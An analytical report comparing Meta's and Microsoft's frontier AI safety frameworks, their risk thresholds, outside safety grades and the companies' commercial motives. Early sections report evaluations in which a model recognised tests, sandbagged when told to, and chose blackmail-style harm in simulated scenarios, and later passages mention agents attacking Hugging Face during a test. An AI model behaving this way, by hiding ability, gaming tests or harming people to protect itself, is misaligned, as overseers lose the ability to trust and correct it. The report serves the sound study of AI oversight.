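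The loss-of-control results are the least settled. Muse Spark solved 42.9% of a set of SWE-bench Verified programming tasks that take people more than an hour. Meta uses about 50% as a sign that a model has the basic skills to automate AI research. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited the benchmark and found flawed tests that reject correct solutions, so the score may understate Muse Spark's ability. More reassuringly, Muse Spark earned a medal in machine-learning competitions 15.8% of the time, far below Meta's 60% reference point. But it used only about four of the 24 hours available on average, so that score may be low partly because it stopped early.

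Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested at a higher rate than any other model the group had observed. Meta found that the model voiced this suspicion in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2.0% from internal ones. Awareness of being tested seemed to affect its behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities. When researchers told Muse Spark to underperform on purpose, a simple monitor caught it more than 90% of the time. Meta concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make its results look credible, and that tests of behaviour cannot rule this out.

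This makes the Agentic Misalignment scores hard to interpret. In this public test, a model working in a simulated company can harm people to protect itself or its goals, for instance through blackmail. Muse Spark acted harmfully in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The framework gives 50% as an example of an acceptable limit for models that have reached certain capabilities. Meta published that limit the day before it launched Muse Spark, so it had probably seen the score already. A limit that allows harm in half of all cases is hard to defend as a safety standard, even in a simulation. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.1%, so Meta may well have fixed most of the problem in three months, but the model may also have become better at recognising the test.

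### The framework and what Meta's leaders have said

LeCun argued that systems far below human intelligence cannot threaten humanity. Under its framework, Meta assesses only whether a model could help with particular steps towards a particular disaster, and by that standard Muse Spark needed safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. A high rating means only that Meta could not rule the danger out, but that is a reason for precautions, which LeCun thought premature.

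The section on loss of control is even further from LeCun's views. Meta considers systems that might deceive evaluators or disable monitors "to accomplish" their objectives. It lists systems that acquire resources "as an instrumental means" to their goals among the emerging risks. Stuart Russell made this argument with his coffee robot example, and LeCun dismissed it in 2019 as relevant only in a fantasy world. Meta published version 1 while LeCun was chief AI scientist and version 2 about three months after he left. Nothing published shows that his departure caused the change, and stronger models and the new law are at least as likely to explain it.

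LeCun said in 2023 that if people could not make superintelligent systems safe, they would not build them. Version 1 of Meta's framework was closer to this position than version 2 is, because "stop development" was the closest Meta's own rules came to such a promise. His comparison with jet engines fits both versions less well. Engineers made jets safe by studying crashes, but Meta's fourth condition singles out harms that are immediate or irreversible, so lessons learned afterward would mostly come too late.

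Zuckerberg can cite the framework as an example of a company setting its own pace responsibly, and Meta's treatment of Muse Spark 1.1 partly supports him. But he wrote in 2024 that most scenarios of catastrophic accidents were science fiction, and Meta now tests for some of their early stages. Meta also says that loss of control may be about as likely with models it uses only internally as with those it releases. Customers cannot punish Meta for faults in a model they never use, so the market incentives Zuckerberg cites give little protection there.

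His August 2026 essay conflicts more directly with the framework. He wrote that any laboratory that does not give self-improving systems substantial computing power will fall behind. The framework requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, for any model that can do the research of a senior Meta engineer or that substantially speeds up AI progress. If further development could substantially contribute to a loss of control, Meta must hold the model back until it has safeguards that work. Meta would be under the greatest pressure to continue at that point, and the decision would be made by Wang, who has called the race to recursive self-improvement one of the riskiest routes to losing control.

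## The thresholds in Microsoft's safety framework, and outside grades for both companies

Microsoft signed the same Seoul commitments as Meta and, like Meta, published its first safety framework in February 2025. The current version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from February 2026. It is much less specific than Meta's about what makes a model dangerous, with no threat scenarios or test scores. But it leaves the final decision on a model to executives who oversee AI governance, whereas at Meta, Alexandr Wang makes that decision and also runs the division that builds the models.

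### From a benchmark screen to a pause

Microsoft first screens a model on general benchmarks for six abilities that it regards as precursors of dangerous ones: general reasoning, science and mathematics, long texts, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and software engineering. It uses a benchmark only if the best models typically score below 70%, so that there is room to see improvement. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored far above 70% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and close to 70% on ARC-AGI-3.

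Microsoft does this screening during a model's main training run, when that run ends, after the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, and before release. It then repeats the screening at least every six months, because better tools and fine-tuning can make a finished model more capable.

General benchmarks may miss a model whose strengths are narrow. MAI Cyber 2 Flash, the security model that Microsoft advertised in November 2026, could be very good at finding software flaws without standing out on tests of spatial reasoning or long texts. Microsoft says it intends to test more directly for dangerous abilities as testing methods mature.

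A model that shows "frontier capabilities" gets a deeper assessment. The first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) defined the phrase as a significant jump beyond existing models in one general ability, or better performance than existing models in most general abilities. A model that only equalled a dangerous rival model would not have met that definition. The revision keeps the phrase but drops the definition. This may let Microsoft catch such a model, but it also gives the company more discretion.

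In the deeper assessment, testers try to bring out everything the model can do. They may fine-tune it, connect it to tools or run several copies together, using about the resources a real attacker would have. They also consider how much the model adds to what people can already do, including with open-weight models. Each capable open release, now including Meta's Muse Spark Open, can therefore make Microsoft's next model look less dangerous.

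Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical in each area, before adding safeguards. It can release a model rated low or medium under its ordinary rules. A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that lower its rating to low or medium, which Microsoft checks by testing it again. In both versions, Microsoft promises that if it can't sufficiently reduce a risk, it will "pause development and deployment" until its safeguards can do so. Suleyman told Bloomberg much the same in December 2025, ten months after the company first put it in writing.

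The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive a recommendation with arguments that the model is now at low or medium risk, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it securely. Internal experts independent of the development team decide when to bring in outside testers. Microsoft also promises internal audits and board oversight. On paper, Microsoft separates roles better than Meta does, but its framework doesn't name the officers, and no outsider can overrule them.

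Security also depends on the rating. For a model rated high, Microsoft promises protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders, but not against foreign states. One measure it gives as an example is letting only core research, safety and security teams access the weights of its most capable models. Microsoft plans to license MAI-Base-2's weights to trusted partners, which would be hard to reconcile with this limit if it rated the model high. Microsoft says security practices need more work before they would be good enough for models rated critical.

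### The high and critical levels

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps an expert make a new weapon, or someone with a scientific education make a known one | Helps an expert make a highly dangerous new weapon, or makes a known one much easier for an unskilled person |
| Cyberattacks | Helps someone of low to medium skill carry out highly destructive attacks | Helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws, or lets well-funded experts use new methods against well-defended targets |
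| Autonomy | Does several days of general work alone, or nearly all coding tasks at an expert's level | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

Most of the levels for weapons and cyberattacks depend on whether a model gives "meaningful uplift", and Microsoft doesn't say how much is meaningful. Suppose 5% of untrained people can complete a dangerous laboratory task unaided and 8% can with a model. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether that uplift is meaningful, because the model raised the success rate by more than half but helped only three more people in a hundred succeed.

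Some of Microsoft's thresholds are worded clearly enough to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of zero-day flaws (ones still unknown to the software's makers) and wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. Microsoft lists discovering new chains of zero-day attacks as an example of high cyber risk, so a model like this would rate at least high before safeguards. It would rate critical if a person with little skill could get the same results from it.

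### The autonomy scale and a current model

The autonomy scale is the easiest to compare with published measurements, because most of its levels refer to how long a task takes a person. The low level covers software tasks of less than an hour. The medium level covers a few hours of work, with people stepping in when something complicated goes wrong. At the high level, a model does several days of work and corrects such errors itself.

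METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, or two working days, at a 50% success rate. But Microsoft's scale doesn't specify a success rate. If a model makes unrecovered errors at a constant rate, a 16-hour horizon at 50% implies these others:

| Required success rate | Longest task | Level on Microsoft's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | High |
| 80% | About 5 hours | Medium |
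| 99% | About 14 minutes | Low |

The same model could therefore fall into any of three levels. The 50% figure seems the most sensible for a safety policy, because someone trying to misuse a model can often retry after a failure. By that standard, Mythos Preview was probably at the high level or very close to it.

The measurements can't show whether a model has reached Microsoft's high level. METR's tasks are mostly software work, but Microsoft's wording refers to "a range of generalist tasks", and METR's figures become unreliable as tasks approach several days of work. A model also reaches the high level if it can do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. Benchmarks are a poor guide to that too, because most consist of self-contained problems, while an expert's job includes working out what the customer needs.

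The critical level is further away. In November 2026 Amodei was still proposing limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, so he evidently didn't think any laboratory had automated the whole process.

The gap between high and critical is very wide. Suppose AI did 90% of the work of AI research almost instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed. Research would go ten times as fast but would not be fully automated, so on a strict reading the model would still rate only high. Microsoft requires further review and safeguards at both levels, so the difference matters mostly for security. Thieves would have great reason to steal such a model, but Microsoft would not have to give it the strongest protection.

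The same test applies to Microsoft's marketing. In November 2026, the company advertised an agent that works around the clock. That claim doesn't put Microsoft's models at the high level, because such an agent can spend all week on ten-minute jobs without finishing one that takes two days. But if customers give the models work that takes days, the company should expect to rate them high before safeguards.

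### Two risks without thresholds

In February 2026 Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. It defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down once it is deployed. Harmful manipulation is the ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale".

Microsoft has not yet set risk levels for either area. It says it is still researching how to test for both before release and how much risk to accept. Until it decides, it can't apply its rule that safeguards must reduce a model's risk to low or medium in these areas. The general promise to pause still covers them, but someone would have to conclude, without an agreed standard, that the risk was too great.

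Microsoft hasn't said how much risk of losing control of an AI system would be too much. This is a serious gap, because its AI chief has promised not to develop a system that could "run away from us". Meta's framework is ahead of Microsoft's here, since it has tests and some example limits for loss of control.

The definition also refers to a model "when deployed". The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. Microsoft could count internal use as deployment, but the framework does not say so.

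The autonomy scale partly covers the same risk, because a system that can't work alone for long is less likely to escape control. But it measures only ability, so an obedient model and one that disables its monitors could get the same rating.

### How the law changed the text

Microsoft has confirmed that the law influenced its revision of the framework. Its change log describes a one-year update "following finalization of" the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and two similar state laws on frontier developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The law's influence on Meta's revision is an inference from timing and content.

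| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that Microsoft screens | Those it expects to be at the frontier, and any trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those that frontier AI laws cover, and some that it fine-tunes heavily |
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and manipulation |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
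| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | When a model's risk changes materially |
| Publication of changes | Where appropriate | Within 30 days, if material |

Each company's list of risks follows the rules it had accepted or could not avoid. Microsoft signed the EU code, which requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Microsoft's framework already covered the first two, and the company added the others in language very similar to the code's. Meta refused to sign the code. Its own revision added loss of control, which California's law also names, but not manipulation, which that law leaves out.

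The law also widened the screen in one respect, because the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old figure. MAI-Base-2 would fall between the two figures, at about 5 × 10^25 operations, if each of its 16,000 processors averaged 10^15 operations a second for 38 days. The framework's first version would probably have covered the model anyway, because Microsoft was aiming for the frontier.

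But Microsoft also loosened its commitments where the law allowed. It had promised to review the framework every six months and now promises a yearly review, which is what California requires. It no longer commits to repeating the deeper assessment on a fixed schedule. The revision also leaves out the first version's mention of automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning. These changes don't prove that Microsoft's staff do less than before, but they leave people outside the company with fewer promises to hold it to.

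Companies have some reason to promise less once the law can penalize them for breaking their promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Microsoft earned about that much in operating income every three and a half minutes in the year to June 2026, so the fine itself is a weak deterrent. A public finding that Microsoft had broken its own safety policy would probably harm it more than the fine.

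Both versions have the same thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and the same promise to pause. Microsoft wrote them before the code was final and before California and New York passed their laws. The law has therefore influenced which models Microsoft checks and which risks it lists, but not, so far, how dangerous a model must be before the company acts.

### OpenAI's models and others that Microsoft sells

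Microsoft says its framework "governs first party frontier model development", meaning models that Microsoft builds itself. The framework covers an outside model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the developer doesn't disclose that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

Few adaptations are that large. At the rate assumed above for MAI-Base-2, one processor running for a week performs about 6 × 10^20 operations, less than a five-thousandth of Microsoft's default figure. Simon Lermen and colleagues needed only one processor to remove the safety training from Llama 2. Microsoft has no reason to do that to a model it sells, but it could make an outside model much better at working without human help while using far less training than the default figure.

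Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude models through its cloud business. If one of them could help an unskilled person make a biological weapon, neither the framework's critical level nor Microsoft's promise to pause would apply. Customers would depend on the developer's own framework and on Microsoft's more general rules.

Those rules do cover outside models. Microsoft's submission to the OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, says the company evaluates AI models and systems across all its uses of the technology and reduces their risks to "an appropriate level", a much looser standard than four defined levels. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central check before release. Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise*, reports that Microsoft has reorganised its internal standard around models, platform services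 and applications, which should make it clearer who is responsible when one company's model runs inside another's product.

Microsoft has relied on OpenAI for this before. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies* graded the policies that companies described to the British government in 2023 and gave Microsoft 75%. Microsoft lost points mainly because its section on scaling up capabilities simply referred to a policy that OpenAI was still writing. Microsoft now has a policy for its own models, which is an improvement, but it still depends largely on OpenAI's judgement about catastrophic risk from OpenAI's models.

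There are good reasons for this division of work. OpenAI can test a model during training and change it, while Microsoft may see only the finished product. Two full assessments of every model would also be expensive. But Microsoft controls the computers on which many customers run these models, so it could refuse to host one that failed its own thresholds, though it doesn't promise to do so in the framework.

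### A study that scores the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, made the most detailed comparison of the two companies' policies. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and a firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the four areas, another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

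| | Meta | Microsoft | Median of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 23% | 7% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 27% | 13% | 17% |
| Reducing risks | 20% | 28% | 21% |
| Governance | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| Overall | 21% | 18% | 18% |

Meta came fourth and Microsoft was at the median, but their strengths were nearly opposite. Meta did best at explaining how a catastrophe might happen. It had the top score for modelling risks, 41%, and scored 75% for describing the outcomes it wanted to prevent. Microsoft scored 49% on security, compared with Meta's 10%, and had the highest score of all for internal audit.

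Microsoft's promise to pause scored lower in the study. Microsoft was one of the eight companies that scored 25% or less on halting development, while Meta was one of four that scored 50%, even though Meta's test at the time applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a threat. Microsoft firmly promises to pause if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk, but it does not specify how to decide when that is the case.

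These scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately ambitious. Anthropic came first with only 34%, and a company that matched the best commitment among the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%. The study also measures what companies have promised, which may be more or less than they do, and it gives credit for a threshold even if it is too high. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Meta's three-point lead over Microsoft is too small to be good evidence that its policy is safer.

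The study graded the 2025 versions of both frameworks. It credits Microsoft with six-monthly reviews, which the company has since dropped, and quotes Meta's "uniquely enable" test, which Meta has since replaced. Microsoft's revised framework would probably score better on identifying risks, its weakest area. The revision adds two risks, describes how Microsoft models threats, and commits the company to open-ended searches for dangers not yet listed, a practice for which no company in the study scored above 10%. It might score slightly lower on governance because reviews are now less frequent.

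### Grades for wider practice

AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard that covers what companies do as well as what they promise, gave Meta 5% and Microsoft 3% in July 2025, when the first versions of both companies' frameworks were in force. Anthropic led with 27%. The Leverhulme Centre, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch measure different things against different standards, so Microsoft's respective scores of 75%, 18% and 3% don't show a decline in its safety work.

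The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Meta came fourth with a D+, or 1.32 on a scale where an A is worth 4. It had come sixth with a D, or 1.10, in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) the previous December.

| Area | Meta, December 2025 | Meta, July 2026 |
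|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ |
| Current harms | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ |

The July grade is based on version 2 of Meta's framework, from April 2026, while the December grade could only have been based on version 1. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with giving more detail on how it identifies and models threats, and with paying outsiders to report faults relevant to catastrophic risk. It wants measurable thresholds and audits of whether Meta follows its own policy. It also criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which could discourage employees from reporting problems.

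The index describes Meta's new provisions on loss of control as a constructive attempt, but the panel judged the industry's efforts on existential safety, including these, "entirely inadequate". The index also lists Meta among four companies that have weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Meta weakened its promise by loosening the wording but hasn't dropped it, since its framework still implies a halt if no safeguard works.

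The institute campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, and the panel includes Stuart Russell, who argued with LeCun about the coffee robot in 2019. Readers who share LeCun's views may therefore expect harsh grades. Because the panel graded every company against the same standards, bias would explain Meta's low grade more easily than its rise from sixth to fourth. The evidence predates Muse Spark 1.1, the attack on Hugging Face and the news that a Meta model had broken into another company.

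Microsoft isn't in the index. The institute chose companies mainly by their models' ranks on a public leaderboard on 11 April 2026 and their continued investment in frontier systems, and it made sure to include companies from North America, Europe and Asia. Microsoft announced MAI-Thinking-1 two months later and MAI-Base-2 in October, so a future edition may well include the company. None of these assessments graded Microsoft's February 2026 framework.

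## What the stances suggest about corporate strategy

Meta and Microsoft have both written frameworks for disasters that some of their own leaders have called remote. The leaders' statements mostly suit their companies. The simplest explanation is that they play down the danger because that is good for business, but the match is weaker evidence of motive than it seems. Cases where a stance did not suit the company, or stayed the same after the company's interests changed, are more useful for judging motive.

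### Meta's interest in cheap models

Advertising brought in about 98% of Meta's revenue in 2025. Meta uses AI to decide which posts and ads people see, so for most of its history AI models have been an expense rather than a product. It benefits when models become cheaper, no matter who improves them, and it loses if a rival can overcharge it for the best model or cut off its access.

Zuckerberg has openly given commercial reasons for releasing Llama. In his July 2024 letter on open source, he wrote that Meta did not depend on selling access to models, so "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest" in research (Fortune, 2025). He also complained in the letter that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want another company to have that power over his AI products. Earlier that year, he had told Dwarkesh Patel that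 Meta would save billions of dollars if openness helped it run its models 10% more efficiently.

A hypothetical example shows why a company that sells access to its models would view releasing the weights differently. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year running their models, and outside developers find a way to cut that by 10% once the weights are public. Each company saves $1 billion. But if one of them also earns $8 billion a year from selling access and loses half of that because customers can now run the model themselves, it ends up $3 billion worse off, while the other is $1 billion better off.

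Meta's business would benefit if people believed that open models are safe and that governments should leave them alone. Its leaders argued both points in 2023 and 2024. Zuckerberg's return to open releases in August 2026 also suits the company. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google increasingly earn money by controlling access to their best models. A free model that is nearly as good limits what they can charge.

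According to eWeek, Zuckerberg also asked that August for fewer American barriers to distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, and defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". This request fits Meta's position even more closely, because distillation mostly helps companies that are behind, as Meta was. He could reply that it also spreads the technology more widely, which he considers a safety measure.

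Meta's interests are now changing. In October it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta published no benchmark results to support this. Developers use the model through Meta's own service, and it will power the paid version of the Muse agent. As Meta earns more from these products, Zuckerberg's 2024 reason for publishing weights becomes weaker. Meta had not said whether it would publish Muse Wonder's weights.

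### Microsoft's interest in manageable risk

Microsoft sells software and computing power to companies and governments. A bank is unlikely to buy AI agents from a supplier that predicts they will destroy civilisation, but it also has no reason to pay for extra controls if the supplier says nothing can go wrong. Microsoft therefore benefits most from saying that the risks are serious and that an experienced supplier can manage them. Nadella, Smith and Suleyman have all said roughly this, although Suleyman emphasises the danger much more.

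Microsoft also resells models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's safety framework leaves responsibility for a model's dangerous abilities with the company that built it, which benefits Microsoft as a reseller.

Microsoft's interests changed when it renegotiated its contract with OpenAI. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that the old cap on the size of Microsoft's models had been "a big limitation", and that the company could now build its own superintelligence while still working closely with OpenAI. He expected Microsoft to take several years to get fully on that path. A company starting such a project has an obvious reason to say that America should accelerate, as Suleyman did in the same interview.

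### Policy conduct since 2024

| Date | Measure | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Opposed it | Commented but took no formal position |
| July and August 2025 | EU code of practice | Refused to sign | Signed |
| From August 2025 | Money for state elections | $65 million | No comparable fund has come to light |
| May 2026 | US government tests of unreleased models | Not named in the agreement | Agreed |
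| September 2026 | White House accord | Signed; Zuckerberg drafted it | Attended but did not sign |

California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow safety plans, and let the state sue over catastrophic harm. In June 2024 Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, sent the bill's author a letter saying that Meta shared the bill's goals but that the bill set "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He had a point, because an early draft required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which nobody can do to copies on other people's computers. Legislators later limited that duty to copies under the developer's control, but Meta still opposed the bill, which the governor vetoed that September.

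Accounts of Microsoft's position on SB 1047 differ. An article in The Markup (2024) about the industry's opposition says that Microsoft, Meta and Google sent lawmakers lengthy letters. LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill* reports that Microsoft had neither formally opposed nor endorsed the bill. Both can be right if Microsoft criticised parts of it without taking a formal position. Microsoft did not support the bill, even though Brad Smith had proposed licences for the most capable models a year earlier and SB 1047 required no licence. Microsoft may have wanted a federal law instead, but endorsing the bill would have been a good way to show that it meant what it said in 2023.

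The two companies split openly over the EU's code of practice, a voluntary set of rules to help developers comply with the AI Act. On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, who had replaced Clegg as Meta's head of global affairs, announced that Meta would not sign. He said the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Foo, 2025, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*). The same day, Smith told Reuters that Microsoft would probably sign. Two weeks later Kroet (2025) reported that Microsoft was among the first 26 signatories. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes Microsoft but not Meta.

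Microsoft had commercial reasons to sign the EU code of practice, since European governments are its customers. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Meta had less to gain from the Commission's approval and was already in conflict with it. Three months earlier, the Commission had fined Meta €200 million over how it made users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising. A general dislike of European regulation therefore explains Meta's refusal to sign at least as well as a particular view of catastrophic risk does.

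The difference in political spending is also large. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had set aside $65 million for state elections, with $20 million for a group in California and $45 million for one working in other states. Both groups support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The total is less than three hours of Meta's revenue, but it could influence a lot of state legislative campaigns, since many cost only a few hundred thousand dollars. Meta also reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, compared with about $10 million for Microsoft, though these figures cover every subject from taxes to child safety.

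Meta's election spending suggests that it wants few AI rules of any kind, and wants to avoid a different set in every state. The spending is weak evidence about Meta's view of catastrophic risk, because most state AI bills deal with other things, such as chatbots for children and automated hiring. Meta also called SB 53, California's 2025 law on catastrophic risk, a positive step when it passed.

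Microsoft accepted more outside testing in May 2026, when it agreed, along with Google and xAI, to give the US government early versions of its models to evaluate before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

### The White House accord

The roles seemed to reverse on 29 September 2026, when Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and Microsoft did not. The one-page accord calls for developers to have internal controls on dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee everything. It originally set no penalties or deadlines.

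The idea for the accord Zuckerberg signed came from his conversation with US House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg discussed the idea with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the executives met President Trump. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the accord's chief architect, though two of them said Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

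Earlier that month he had told NBC News that the industry did not need to coordinate. The accord is a form of coordination, since its signatories promise to meet regularly to develop common standards, but it covers only checks and leaves each company free to choose its own speed. That approach fits Zuckerberg's beliefs and also suits a company that is trying to catch up. Amodei signed as well, so a signature is very weak evidence of whether a company wants a slowdown.

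It is harder to tell why Microsoft didn't sign. Nadella attended the White House lunch but was not among the six signatories, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* also reported. Microsoft has given no public reason. Amazon didn't sign either, and both companies sell other developers' models through their cloud businesses, so they may have seen the accord as a matter for the developers. Microsoft probably didn't object to outside auditors, since it had already accepted the EU code and government testing, which are more demanding.

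The accord has since become more specific. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, Trump administration officials met the six signatories on 3 December, and the signatories agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. They also agreed to aim for a first board committee review by 31 January 2027. Meta had already said in August that its independent directors would have authority over the safety criteria for future models, eWeek reported. That would limit Alexandr Wang's power to approve his own division's models. But companies still face no penalty for missing a deadline, and Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect Meta's directors.

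### Whether the stances changed with the interests

If a leader's stance depends on a business interest, it should change when the interest does.

LeCun's well-known statements about AI catastrophe all come from after Facebook hired him in 2013, so they can't show what he thought before he had a stake in the company. But he kept the same view after leaving Meta, even though he only now stands to profit from being right about language models. That consistency is good evidence that he believes what he says.

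Yann LeCun's sincerity is not evidence that Meta had purer motives for giving him a platform. A company doesn't have to persuade anyone to adopt a convenient opinion if it can hire someone who already holds it. Meta benefited for years from having a Turing Award winner tell the public that AI was not going to kill anyone. LeCun's opinion of language models was inconvenient for Meta, and it did not stop the company from putting Alexandr Wang above him.

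Suleyman published *The Coming Wave* six months before he joined Microsoft. He was running an AI start-up at the time and had little to gain commercially from warning that AI might be impossible to contain. He has stood by that warning since, which suggests that the belief is his own.

His proposals have shifted more. In 2023 he wanted governments to license advanced AI and use the supply of chips to slow it down. In November 2025, soon after Microsoft won the right to build superintelligence, he called for acceleration. In September 2026 he again called for laboratories to coordinate, but he aimed his harshest criticism at the training methods of Anthropic, a Microsoft competitor. His job may have affected how fast he thinks the industry should go and whose mistakes he notices. The attack on Hugging Face is a more innocent explanation for the last change and probably accounts for some of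 it.

Meta's openness followed its interests most closely. When it released Llama 2 in July 2023, it said outside developers would "stress test" its models and help fix them (Fortune, 2023). Zuckerberg made much the same argument a year later. He became more cautious in the summer of 2025, just as Meta began spending heavily to compete for the best models. By October 2026, Meta was publishing its second-best models but not its best ones.

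Meta may have become more cautious out of concern for profit or for safety, and this pattern doesn't show which. The most capable models are usually both the most valuable and the most dangerous, so either concern would lead a company to keep them closed. Finding a model that had lost commercial value without becoming any safer would help distinguish the two motives.

Meta promised in August to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which was then its most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune (2026). It published them on 15 October, after releasing Muse Spark 1.3 and, on 12 October, Muse Wonder. By then Meta had much less to lose by giving the model away, but the model was as capable as it had been in August. That favours a commercial explanation for the timing. The explanation is open to doubt, though, because Meta made the promise while the model was still its best and used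 some of the time to give the open version extra safety training.

### Why a match is weak evidence of motive

People can usually find a business interest to match whatever a company says. If Meta had demanded strict licences for AI, critics would have said it wanted to burden start-ups that couldn't afford lawyers. They say this about Anthropic, and could have said it about Microsoft in 2023. Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission has warned of rules that work as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Likewise, a slowdown might preserve the leaders' advantage, or it could give Meta and Microsoft time to catch up.

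A simple calculation gives a sense of how little a match should change anyone's mind. Suppose a leader who cares only about profit has a 90% chance of taking the stance that suits the company. A sincere leader might have a 60% chance, because companies tend to promote people who agree with them. Someone who starts out thinking the two kinds of leader equally likely, and then sees a convenient stance, should conclude:

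P(profit only | convenient stance) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

An inconvenient stance is more informative. On the same assumptions, it raises the chance that the leader is sincere from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. The percentages are made up, but the conclusion holds as long as sincere leaders often have convenient opinions.

Zuckerberg and Nadella have each taken at least one position that is inconvenient for their company. Zuckerberg opposes American restrictions on foreign open models, although Meta now advertises the most capable American one and would face less competition if Washington banned the Chinese ones. Nadella has endorsed "deliberate pacing" and told developers to stop when their agents break into other systems, while Microsoft is racing to build and sell agents. Neither man has yet lost anything by taking these positions, so they are modest evidence of sincerity.

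### Explanations for the frameworks

There are several possible reasons why a company might write rules for catastrophes that its leaders play down, and they don't exclude one another.

Legal compliance explains the revisions of 2026 much better than it explains the first versions. In February 2025 neither California's SB 53 nor the EU code existed. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025) noted that Meta had promised at the Seoul summit to publish thresholds, but no American law required it to follow them. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission says developers of the most advanced models must address weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These duties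 apply whether or not a company signed the code. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue, which would be about $6 billion for Meta, far more than California can impose for a violation.

But Meta's framework still has no thresholds for manipulation. A company that wrote such a framework mainly to satisfy European regulators would probably have included them, though Meta may cover manipulation in documents that only regulators see.

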